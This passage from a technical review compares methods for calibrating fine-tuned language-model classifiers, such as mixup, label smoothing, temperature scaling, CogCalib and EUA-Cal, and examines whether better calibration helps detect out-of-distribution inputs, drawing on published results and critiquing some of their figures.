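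Plain mixup also reduced accuracy, by about a point on SNLI and Quora and by 4.4 points on SWAG. The guided version stayed within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning on all three.

### Why mixup helped in one study and hurt in the other

Mixup lowered BERT's ECE on all six of Kong and colleagues' tasks, where it started at 6.7% or more, but raised it on all three of Park and Caragea's original sources, where it started at 2.7% or less. ECE after mixup was similar in the two studies, at 4.2% to 9.0% in Kong and colleagues' and 7.1% to 9.0% in Park and Caragea's. Kong and colleagues also tuned the mixing parameter $\alpha$, choosing from four values between 0.1 and 0.4 to minimise ECE, while Park and Caragea fixed it at 0.4.

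Park and Caragea's results suggest that their mixup models were overconfident, so mixup probably did not simply remove too much confidence. The mixup model was 88.8% accurate on SNLI and 69.2% accurate on MNLI. If it was overconfident on both, its average confidence was roughly 97% on SNLI and 89% on MNLI, an ordinary decline for a harder test. If it was underconfident on both, its confidence was about 81% and 50%, a much steeper fall than is usual for BERT. The first reading is more plausible, and it implies that the mixup model was more confident on SNLI than ordinary BERT, whose confidence was about 93%.

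Blended labels should not have this effect. Park and Caragea did not retrain the ordinary models, so some of the difference may come from other differences between the training runs. For example, Desai and Durrett could stop a run early, and a mixup model that trained for longer might well have become more confident. Park and Caragea's experiment is weak evidence that mixup itself harms calibration.

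A third study found a small benefit from mixup. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 methods on RoBERTa with three datasets, using either all the training data or a tenth of it. Mixup lowered ECE in all six cases. On questions sorted into six types, it reduced an already low ECE from 2.4% to 1.6%, although the test set has only 500 questions. On 20 Newsgroups, with all the training data, ECE fell only from 9.5% to 8.7%.

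Kim and colleagues chose settings for accuracy, which put some methods at a disadvantage. The entropy penalty had the best average of the alternatives in the table from Kong and colleagues, who tried weights of 0.05 and above. Kim and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, and ECE on 20 Newsgroups fell only from 9.5% to 9.4%. The two studies got different results for the entropy penalty, but together they suggest that its weight matters a lot.

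Kim and colleagues' most effective single change was to replace cross-entropy with the Brier loss, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the one-hot label. Together with the entropy penalty, the Brier loss reduced ECE on the 20 newsgroups to 6.8%. Adding mixup and averaging several separately trained models lowered it to 3.7%, with slightly higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. The same combination raised ECE on the question types from 2.4% to 2.8%, so adding remedies does not always lower ECE. They did not test temperature scaling.

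### Training a model to predict its mistakes

Every remedy so far adjusts the classifier's own probabilities. One can also train a second predictor to estimate whether the classifier's answer is right. Chen and colleagues compared several such predictors with fixed methods such as temperature scaling. They ran the classifier on a held-out set, labelled each answer right or wrong, and trained the predictors on these labels. One predictor was a small network that read the classifier's internal vectors. Another was a separate T5 model that read the original text and the classifier's answer. In three other versions, the classifier itself learned to judge its answers.

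The table gives results for T5 classifiers on sentence pairs (MNLI), Amazon reviews and online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The last two columns show the classifiers' average confidence in their right and wrong answers on the Amazon reviews.

| Method | ECE, MNLI | ECE, Amazon | ECE, comments | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.4% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 97.0% | 82.1% |
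| Temperature scaling | 2.8% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 73.2% |
| Label smoothing | 3.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 86.9% | 74.1% |
| Altered copies of training texts | 9.2% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Average of several models | 8.3% | 4.2% | 8.5% | 97.1% | 81.1% |
| Small predictor | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.5% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| T5 predictor | 12.2% | 20.7% | 19.9% | 77.0% | 3.4% |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on all three datasets, but Chen and colleagues prefer the trained predictors because the better ones gave wrong answers much lower confidence. The Amazon results show why ECE alone can mislead. The small predictor had an ECE of only 5.1%, yet it gave right and wrong answers the same confidence, which makes it useless for finding mistakes. The T5 predictor separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, but its ECE was 20.7% because its average confidence was only 70% for a classifier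 that was right 91% of the time. A further correction fitted on held-out data could remove much of this error without losing the separation.

Under domain shift, neither label smoothing nor temperature scaling was consistently better. Each classifier was tested on two shifted test sets, and label smoothing had the lower ECE on three of the six. The T5 predictor had a higher ECE than temperature scaling on five. Its low confidence helped on the hard sentence pairs of ANLI, where the classifier was 31% accurate and the predictor's average confidence was 42%, compared with 75% after temperature scaling. But its confidence was too low on a set of film reviews, at 35% when accuracy was 70%.

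These predictors also need a lot of labelled data. When Chen and colleagues used their smallest held-out set for the Amazon classifier, the T5 predictor's confidence in wrong answers was 39% instead of 3%. They acknowledge that they assumed a large held-out set, and that a developer with few labelled examples would have to decide how many to take from the main task.

### Restraining confidence on known examples

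Wang and colleagues, who found that training on familiar facts makes models overconfident, designed CogCalib to restrain confidence only on examples the model already knows. The loss for a training example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y + \alpha\, I\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}, \qquad I = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } -\ln p_y \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is a penalty on high confidence, and $\alpha$ is its weight. If the threshold $t$ is 0.7, an example whose correct answer has a probability of 0.6 counts as known because its loss, 0.51, is below the threshold. An example with a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, so the model learns it in the ordinary way.

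Training starts with a short phase to teach the model the answer format, since an unfamiliar format can raise the loss on facts it has already learned. CogCalib then resets the threshold $t$ at intervals. It checks which answers the model gets right on a small labelled set and picks the value of $t$ that best separates the losses on right answers from those on wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, this rule sorted examples with about 99% accuracy. "Known" therefore means "answered correctly at this point in training", and more examples qualify as the model learns.

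Wang and colleagues tested three penalties: label smoothing, the entropy penalty, and margin-based label smoothing, which acts only when the gap between logits exceeds a set margin. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on five multiple-choice tasks and two with open-ended answers. CogCalib reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These are some of the multiple-choice results:

| Task | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Average of three models | CogCalib, smoothing | CogCalib, entropy |
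|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5% | 12.3% | 13.1% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| WinoGrande, small | 20.5% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 14.8% | 11.5% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9.5% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 7.7% |

Label smoothing on only the known examples gave accuracy at least as high as ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks. Smoothing every example, or the same number of randomly chosen ones, gave lower accuracy and higher ECE, which supports the decision not to smooth unknown examples.

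The comparison with temperature scaling is less convincing. On BoolQ, the model was 90.1% accurate but still had an ECE of 7.7% after scaling, so its average confidence was probably close to 98%. Wang and colleagues fitted the temperature on 1,000 held-out questions, and a good fit should have brought confidence much nearer to 90%. They describe using gradient descent to minimise ECE, which changes abruptly as predictions move between bins. The usual method minimises cross-entropy instead. In other studies of models this size, a temperature fitted on similar questions worked much better. *Bayesian-LoRA*, for example, reports an ECE of 4.6% on ARC-Challenge after temperature scaling.

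The smoothing strength may explain part of CogCalib's success. At a strength of 0.1, the target probability for the correct answer is about 0.9. The model's ECE was lowest on BoolQ, where its accuracy was 90.2%, and highest on the small WinoGrande set, where its accuracy was 80.1%. Confidence that settled near 90% on every task, regardless of accuracy, would produce this pattern. CogCalib's entropy version was sensitive to its weight. On ARC-Challenge, ECE was 7.2% at the chosen weight of 0.1, but between 15% and 16% at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.125, worse than with the paper's temperature scaling.

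CogCalib lowered ECE on tasks other than the one used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, ECE on psychology questions was 23.4% with ordinary training, 21.3% with temperature scaling, and between 9.5% and 14.8% with the three versions of CogCalib. The entropy version was the worst calibrated of the three on OpenBookQA and the best on psychology, as would happen if it lowered confidence generally. Temperature scaling transferred especially badly when the temperature was fitted on long answers. For a model fine-tuned on HotpotQA's open-ended questions, it raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 12.7% to 40.7%, while the CogCalib versions had ECEs of 3.8% to 11.5%.

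### Newer tests on large models

In Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, the remedy is to keep an early copy of the model as a reference. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the model before fine-tuning or after its first 5 to 15 steps. It then penalises the KL divergence between the early model's probabilities and the current ones. A second penalty uses the early model's internal vectors. It averages them for each answer label and sets a softer target for examples that lie far from the average for their own label. Xie and colleagues compared this with 11 other ways of training Llama3-8B, including these:

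| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 81.3% |
| Label smoothing | 15.2% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 79.8% |
| Focal loss | 13.0% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 80.9% |
| Mixup | 10.5% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 79.6% |
| Evidential training | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 81.0% |
| EUA-Cal | 3.6% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 80.9% |

(All three datasets contain science questions. The evidential method, IB-EDL, trains the model to output an amount of evidence for each answer and limits how much evidence it can claim.)

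The smoothing strength and the model's accuracy largely explain label smoothing's scores, including its weak result on ARC-Challenge. Xie and colleagues used a strength of 0.05 throughout, which gives the correct answer a target of 0.9625 when there are four options. If the model's confidence settled at that target, its ECE would be the target minus its accuracy, or 16.4% on ARC-Challenge, 4.3% on ARC-Easy and 3.4% on SciQ. The measured values were all within about a point of these. A stronger setting would have suited ARC-Challenge better, and Xie and colleagues could have found this using held-out data. They did choose the strengths of their own two penalties, from a range of 0.1 to 0.3.

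The choice of bins also affects the ranking. With bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, the evidential method's error on ARC-Challenge was 10.0% instead of 4.0%, while EUA-Cal's was 4.2%. EUA-Cal's lead is therefore more reliable than the evidential method's second place. After training on ARC-Easy, EUA-Cal also had the lowest ECE on two of three shifted tests, including everyday-knowledge questions, where its ECE was 12.5% against 25.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. But Xie and colleagues left out temperature scaling, which fits only a single number, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on the original sources that method could have achieved.

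*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that label smoothing also helps models stay calibrated during instruction tuning, where the "classes" are all the tokens in the vocabulary. The exception is models that combine a large vocabulary with short internal vectors. Smoothing has little to correct in these models because they have difficulty becoming overconfident.

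### Choosing a remedy

A developer who has labelled examples from the setting where people will use the model should begin with ordinary fine-tuning and a fitted temperature, then use the resulting score as the baseline for any method that needs more computation. Temperature scaling did poorly in two studies, one on newsgroups and one with CogCalib, but the held-out data or the fitting procedure could plausibly explain those results. Samplawski and colleagues also recommend temperature scaling after testing Bayesian methods.

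Changing the training makes more sense when the developer expects domain shift and has no labels from the new source. Guided mixup, CogCalib and EUA-Cal all did better than ordinary fine-tuning in that setting. Their gains may partly reflect lower confidence overall, so the developer should check that the model doesn't become underconfident on the original task. The developer should also use held-out calibration scores to choose the strength of any regulariser, because tuning for accuracy made the entropy penalty almost useless.

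The evidence does not support an overall ranking, because none of these studies tests Kong and colleagues' regularisers, guided mixup, CogCalib and EUA-Cal on the same model, and only Park and Caragea scale the outputs of every method they test. For BERT on small datasets, Kong and colleagues' results give good reason to try the on-manifold regulariser, preferably with a radius above the default, but it is simpler to try label smoothing first and then check its strength.

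## Does better calibration improve out-of-distribution detection?

ECE depends only on in-distribution test data, so a remedy for miscalibration can help detect OOD inputs only if it also changes how the model treats unfamiliar text. Only some remedies do this, and the apparent size of the benefit depends on how researchers score detection.

### Level and order

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, whereas ECE depends mainly on their level. Temperature scaling shows how far the two can come apart. If the logits of a two-class model differ by a margin $m$, its confidence at temperature $T$ is

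$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}},$$

which rises with $m$ at every temperature. An input with higher confidence than another before scaling still has higher confidence afterwards. Scaling might cut the model's ECE from 10% to 1%, but its AUROC for detecting OOD inputs would stay exactly the same.

With more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two messages gets the higher confidence. Suppose a familiar message leaves a ten-class model undecided between two topics, so that its largest logit is 1.5 above the second and far above the rest. For an unfamiliar message, the largest logit is 4 above each of the other nine. Before scaling, the confidences are 0.82 for the familiar message and 0.86 for the unfamiliar one, which is the wrong order for detection. A temperature of 2 corrects the order by changing them to 0.68 and 0.45. But if the two messages had swapped logits, the same temperature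 would have made a correct order wrong, so there is no general reason to expect scaling to improve detection.

Changes to training, such as mixup and label smoothing, can alter the order more because they produce a different network. Experiments are needed to determine whether the new order is better.

### A detection score based on level

Kong and colleagues argue that AUROC is the wrong measure, because a model can get a high AUROC while giving OOD inputs very high confidence. Their alternative, NBAUCC, flags every input whose confidence is below a threshold and averages the F1 score over $M = 50$ evenly spaced thresholds:

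$$\text{NBAUCC}_{\tau} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_1\!\left(\frac{i\,\tau}{M}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the highest threshold allowed, which is 0.5 in their main results. They illustrate the score with two classifiers, each tested on two known inputs and two OOD inputs:

| Classifier | Known inputs | OOD inputs | AUROC | NBAUCC up to 0.5 | NBAUCC up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
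| Second | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.15 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Both classifiers rank the inputs perfectly. The first classifier's confidences are all at least 0.5, so every threshold up to 0.5 flags nothing and gives an F1 of 0. For the second, thresholds up to 0.10 flag nothing, the five from 0.11 to 0.15 flag one of the two OOD inputs (an F1 of 2/3), and the other 35 flag both (an F1 of 1). Its average F1 is $(5 \times 2/3 + 35)/50$, or about 0.77.

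The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 0.417 for both classifiers. This cannot be right, because both rank the inputs perfectly, which gives an AUPR of 1. The reported value matches a reversed ranking, with the OOD inputs in third and fourth place. Precision is then 1/3 at the first OOD input and 2/4 at the second, which average 0.417. The calculation probably treated high confidence as a sign of an OOD input. The error doesn't affect the comparison, because the two classifiers rank the inputs identically.

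A score that favours low confidence can be useful in practice because developers seldom have samples of the OOD inputs their users will send, so they can't search for the best threshold. The second classifier works perfectly at any threshold from just above 0.15 to 0.90, but the first does so only between 0.85 and 0.90.

However, developers can set a threshold without any OOD samples. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) describes the usual convention, which is to choose a threshold that a large share of in-distribution inputs, such as 95%, will pass. In the example, a threshold of 0.90 would pass both in-distribution inputs and flag both OOD inputs with either classifier. A threshold of 0.5 makes more sense for finding mistakes on in-distribution inputs, since a calibrated model's answers below that confidence are wrong more often than right. It has no such meaning for OOD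 inputs, because every answer to them is wrong at any confidence.

The limit also makes the score depend on the number of classes. A two-class model's confidence is never below 0.5, so its NBAUCC up to 0.5 is always zero, even if it separates known and OOD inputs perfectly.

### Detection after regularised training

Kong and colleagues ran two kinds of detection test. The harder kind used OOD texts from held-out classes in the same collection as the training data, and the easier kind used texts from another collection. The table gives NBAUCC up to 0.5, multiplied by 100. The last row gives the score for a detector that flags every input, which is not from the paper but was calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

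| Method | Newsgroups: 5 held-out topics | Science: 34 held-out categories | Yahoo: 2 held-out topics | Newsgroups: film reviews | Science: news stories | Yahoo: Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7 | 23.1 | 8.4 | 21.7 | 49.8 | 13.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.6 | 28.1 | 11.6 | 32.6 | 53.3 | 20.3 |
| Label smoothing | 5.7 | 27.1 | 12.0 | 41.1 | 58.5 | 19.8 |
| Entropy penalty | 8.8 | 27.7 | 13.8 | 47.0 | 56.7 | 23.5 |
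| Both regularisers | 9.7 | 35.6 | 14.9 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 29.4 |
| Flagging everything | 36.8 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 44.7 | 55.9 |

On all six tests, their method scored higher than every other method they trained. The largest gain was on film reviews, where the score nearly tripled, but it rose by only seven points on held-out newsgroup topics.

On four of the six tests, including all three with held-out classes, even their method scored below a detector that flags everything. Thresholds up to 0.5 missed most of the OOD texts in those tests because the models were still too confident about them. Confidence may still have been useful there, since a higher threshold might have worked well.

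Temperature scaling improved the score on every test, although Kong and colleagues write that it cannot improve calibration on OOD data. Scaling usually changes the order of the confidences very little, so most of this gain probably comes from lowering them overall. Some of the gain from the regularisers must also come from lower confidence, but the paper gives no AUROC results that would show how much.

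The scores with a limit of 1 provide a partial check because they include high thresholds. On film reviews, the regularised model scored 66.4 and ordinary fine-tuning 42.9, a ratio of 1.5. On held-out newsgroup topics, they scored 23.2 and 13.5, a ratio of 1.7, and the entropy penalty came close to the regularised model with 22.1. With a limit of 0.5, the ratios were about 3 and 3.6. The regularised model's average F1 of 66% on film reviews means that it reaches at least 66% at some threshold, about twice the F1 from flagging everything. Its confidence therefore separates film reviews from newsgroup messages fairly well. Ordinary BERT might do so too at its best threshold, but the average doesn't show how well it does there.

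Training with one regulariser at a time gives the clearest evidence on the link between calibration and detection, because it produced models with similar ECEs but very different detection scores. These scores again use a limit of 0.5.

| Regulariser and radius | ECE, 20 topics | Detecting film reviews | ECE, 15 topics | Detecting held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 21.7 | 9.2% | 2.7 |
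| Off-manifold, 0.001 | 8.0% | 55.4 | 6.5% | 6.2 |
| On-manifold, 0.0001 | 6.8% | 43.9 | 4.5% | 5.3 |
| On-manifold, 0.001 | 4.4% | 38.0 | 3.5% | 7.4 |
| On-manifold, 0.01 | 5.0% | 35.8 | 2.8% | 7.9 |
| Both, 0.0001 and 0.001 | 4.4% | 63.9 | 3.7% | 9.7 |

On the 20 topics, the on-manifold regulariser with a radius of 0.001 had the same ECE as the combination, but it scored 38.0 at detecting film reviews, while the combination scored 63.9. The model trained with only the off-manifold regulariser was worse calibrated than every other regularised model, but it detected film reviews better than all of them except the combination. A developer who wants to detect text from other sources therefore has a reason to keep the off-manifold regulariser, even though it isn't needed for a low ECE.

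Calibration and detection were more closely related on the held-out topics. As the radius of the on-manifold regulariser grew from 0.0001 to 0.01, ECE fell and detection improved. Kong and colleagues suggest that this regulariser can help detect OOD texts from a similar source. One possible reason is that messages about unseen topics resemble the training messages in style and format, so training that lowers confidence on the training messages also lowers it on the unseen topics.

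### Good calibration from cue words

A model can be well calibrated on its test set for reasons that don't apply to other data. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and three similar models on eight classification tasks and measured how often the models' predictions relied on "shortcuts". They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the three words that influenced it most were also among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset.

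On AG News, a news topic classification task, all five models had an ECE of about 1%, yet 92% to 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts. The models treated words such as "President" and "Minister" as signs of world news. These shortcuts can work well on test stories from the same source, where the words appear with the same topics about as often as in training. The same words would probably also make a model confident about a text that contains them but covers an unrelated subject.

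Bihani and Rayz go further and conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results don't support this as a general rule. When sorting questions by type, BERT relied on shortcuts most often (97.4%) and had by far the worst calibration (an ECE of 39%).

Some of their ECEs for two-class tasks also look wrong. On film-review sentiment they range from 44% to 47%, while the models' F1 scores, calculated from other figures in the paper, were 90% to 95%. A model that is right 94% of the time can be overconfident by at most six points on average, so nearly all of its answers would need a confidence close to 0.5 to produce an ECE that high. More likely, the calculation used the probability of the positive class instead of the model's confidence, which would treat a confident and correct negative answer as an error of nearly 100%.

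The study also defines shortcuts broadly, counting "awesome" as a shortcut for predicting a positive review even though the word is good evidence of one. The results show that a model can have a low ECE and still rely heavily on individual words, but not that a low ECE is a warning sign.

### Calibration can make mistakes harder to find

Calibration might seem more likely to help with finding mistakes on in-distribution inputs, since these are the inputs on which ECE compares confidence with accuracy. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested this on image classifiers. In their experiments, AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. These are the results for a 110-layer network:

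| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 84.2% |

Mixup lowered this network's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 3.0%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.6%. However, mixup made mistakes harder to find, and focal loss made them no easier to find. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with other networks and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

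They attribute this to the methods lowering confidence on correct answers, which increases its overlap with confidence on wrong ones. This matches the earlier finding that label smoothing squeezes the logits of easy and hard examples into the same narrow range. They also report that mixup and label smoothing worsen the ECE computed on correct answers alone. That is weaker evidence of harm, because accuracy on correct answers is 100% by definition, so any reduction in confidence raises the ECE.

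Temperature scaling had little effect on AUROC, as expected from the argument about order. AUROC was slightly lower than without scaling when Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature on held-out data, and only negligibly higher when they chose it on the test set itself.

AUROC also leaves out the classifier's accuracy. A user who discards the least confident answers cares about the error rate among the rest, which depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues averaged this error rate over every share of discarded answers. By this measure, mixup was slightly better than ordinary training for three of their four networks on CIFAR-100, even though its AUROC was no higher. On CIFAR-10, mixup was worse for all four.

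A later study of image classifiers, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), finds that popular methods for OOD detection also tend to make mistakes harder to find, so a method can improve one use of confidence while harming another. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) replies to Zhu and colleagues that, with suitable techniques, calibration can help find mistakes in certain tasks. The disagreement is partly about scope, since Zhu and colleagues tested particular methods and did not prove that every improvement in calibration does harm.

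### Measuring distance instead of confidence

Some researchers leave the classifier's confidence aside and compare the text itself with the training data. Uppaal and colleagues did this with RoBERTa before any fine-tuning. They used the model to turn each training text into a vector $h(x)$, then computed the average vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the vectors vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text from the nearest class (here squared) is

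$$d(x) = \min_c\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which known texts vary little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a difference of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in the first but five in the second. The difference in the second feature is therefore much stronger evidence that the text is unusual. Uppaal and colleagues also tried a simpler detector, the distance to the most similar training text.

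With 20 Newsgroups as the known data and texts from seven other sources as OOD inputs, the frozen model's Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 99% to 100%, including 100% on the film reviews that Kong and colleagues used. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the AUROCs fell to between 94.5% and 98.1%. Fine-tuning therefore made text from other sources somewhat harder to recognise, as the forgetting explanation would predict.

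They tracked several detectors during fine-tuning, using RTE, a set of sentence pairs, as the out-of-distribution inputs. One detector was the energy score, $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which reflects the overall level of the logits, information that the softmax discards. For instance, logits of 10 and 6 give the same confidence as logits of 4 and 0, but their energy scores are about 10 and 4.

| Detector | AUROC after 1 epoch | AUROC after 10 epochs |
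|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 75.7% | 83.3% |
| Energy score | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Distance to nearest text | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1% | 94.5% |

Both distances did better than confidence throughout. Detection by confidence improved with training, even after accuracy had levelled off. Between the fourth and tenth epochs, accuracy rose only from 85.1% to 85.8%, while the AUROC rose from 81.6% to 83.3%. Chen and colleagues found that ECE grows in this phase of fine-tuning. If it also grew here, detection improved slightly while calibration got worse. Uppaal and colleagues did not measure ECE in this experiment, and each of their results comes from a single run.

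Like outlier exposure, the frozen model detects where a text comes from, even if the known labels still apply to it. Its AUROC was 99.6% when the known data were long film reviews from IMDB and the new texts were short film reviews from another collection.

The frozen model did much worse on held-out classes from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split HuffPost news stories into known and unknown categories. With the frozen model, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.0%, close to chance, and distance to the nearest text had one of 81.6%. Fine-tuning raised these to 87.7% and 92.5%. Before fine-tuning, texts from one source form a single cluster. Fine-tuning on the known categories splits this cluster by class, and stories from unknown categories tend to fall between the resulting clusters.

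Training only a new classification layer on top of the frozen model would preserve its ability to recognise text from other sources, but the resulting classifier is much less accurate. On the newsgroups, the best version of this approach reached 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 86% after ten. A developer can avoid this trade-off by keeping a frozen copy for detection and using the fine-tuned model for answers.

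### Larger models and closely related classes

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the smallest with LoRA to write the name of the correct class, and took its confidence from the probability of the first token of that name. Their hardest tests used requests to a virtual assistant. Half of the request types within one field, such as banking, were known, and the other half were OOD. These are the AUROCs for banking:

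| Model | Confidence | Cosine distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 67.0% | 79.3% | 82.1% |
| LLaMA-7B, original | 72.0% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| LLaMA-65B, original | 82.3% | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 93.6% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of detector. Moving from RoBERTa to the fine-tuned LLaMA raised the AUROC of confidence by 27 points. Within that LLaMA model, moving from confidence to cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, added less than three. The smaller gain could still matter in practice, because at a threshold that accepted 95% of known requests, confidence also accepted 26.9% of the unknown ones, compared with 14.7% for cosine distance.

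The remaining mistakes involved requests close in meaning to a known class. When the known class was the balance of a bank account, the fine-tuned RoBERTa accepted most questions about the balance on a bill. LLaMA usually distinguished the two but still failed on some of the closest wordings.

Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's advantage to the way its vectors spread out. The average cosine similarity between two requests was 0.999 in RoBERTa and 0.47 in LLaMA-7B, so RoBERTa's vectors point in nearly the same direction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the original RoBERTa's cosine distance had an AUROC of 99.8% for texts from other sources when newsgroups were the known data. Detection only requires ranking unknown texts as farther from the known data than known texts are, and tiny differences in angle can be enough for that. The similarity between vectors may matter more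 when the known and unknown classes are closely related.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats harmful prompts as OOD inputs. Its filter, T3, uses three frozen text encoders to turn prompts into vectors, then flags prompts whose vectors are unusually positioned relative to those of about 40,000 ordinary, safe prompts. It therefore needs no harmful examples for training. On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful ones, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

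These tests have the same weakness as the tests on film reviews. The safe prompts came from collections of instructions and the harmful texts from other datasets, so T3 could partly be detecting a text's source. Ganguly and colleagues address this to some extent by also testing T3 on a benchmark of harmless prompts that safety filters tend to reject. They report 75% fewer wrongful refusals there than with traditional methods.

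### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

The original model can also help to detect OOD text through the probabilities it gives to words. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to predict the in-distribution text itself, without class labels. They then scored each new text by the ratio

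$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)},$$

where each probability is the product of the model's probabilities for all the tokens in the text. A high ratio suggests an OOD input. Suppose the base model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The ratio is 0.006/0.072, or 0.08, so fine-tuning has made the phrase much more predictable. On an unfamiliar phrase with the same base probabilities, the fine-tuned model might give 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, for a ratio of 1.5.

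The method has a basis in statistics. If we knew the true distributions of in-distribution and OOD text, their ratio would be the best possible detector. We don't know the distribution of OOD text, so the method uses the base model's distribution instead, assuming that OOD inputs will look like ordinary human language.

The fine-tuned model's probability alone does not reliably identify out-of-distribution text, because longer texts have lower probabilities. Newsgroup messages are much longer than the sentences in the film-review collection, and when Zhang and colleagues used this probability to tell them apart, the AUROC was 0.8%, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of texts in the wrong order. The ratio largely cancels the effect of length, and its AUROC was 100%.

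The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on harder tests. The first three tests use requests to virtual assistants. In the last two, the model trained only on legitimate messages and had to detect spam. The last column gives AUROCs for an earlier method that uses class labels.

| Test | Likelihood alone | Ratio | Method with class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
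| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |
| Enron emails | 72.1% | 99.1% | – |
| Text messages | 96.0% | 86.6% | – |

On CLINC150, which has 150 known classes, the ratio did worst relative to the method that uses labels. The OOD requests resemble the known ones in style, so a detector needs information about which requests the classes cover, and the ratio lacks it. A model with 13 billion parameters did no better (91.5%).

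Text-message spam violates the assumption behind the method. It often contains deliberate misspellings, and the base model also assigns these low probability, so the ratio stays low. The larger model's ratio performed even worse, with an AUROC of 81.0%.

Short questions are difficult too. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect general questions sent to a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics. On reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 21.4%, worse than chance. Because the model tends to respond to unrelated questions with pointless calculations, they had it write an answer and computed the ratio for that answer instead. This raised the AUROC to 63.8%, and using the ratio for the answer given the question raised it to 73.9%. But for a model specialised in law, the same SQuAD questions gave 90.8% with the answer alone and only 39.2% with the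 answer given the question. A developer would therefore need some sample OOD questions to choose between the versions, which makes the method less appealing.
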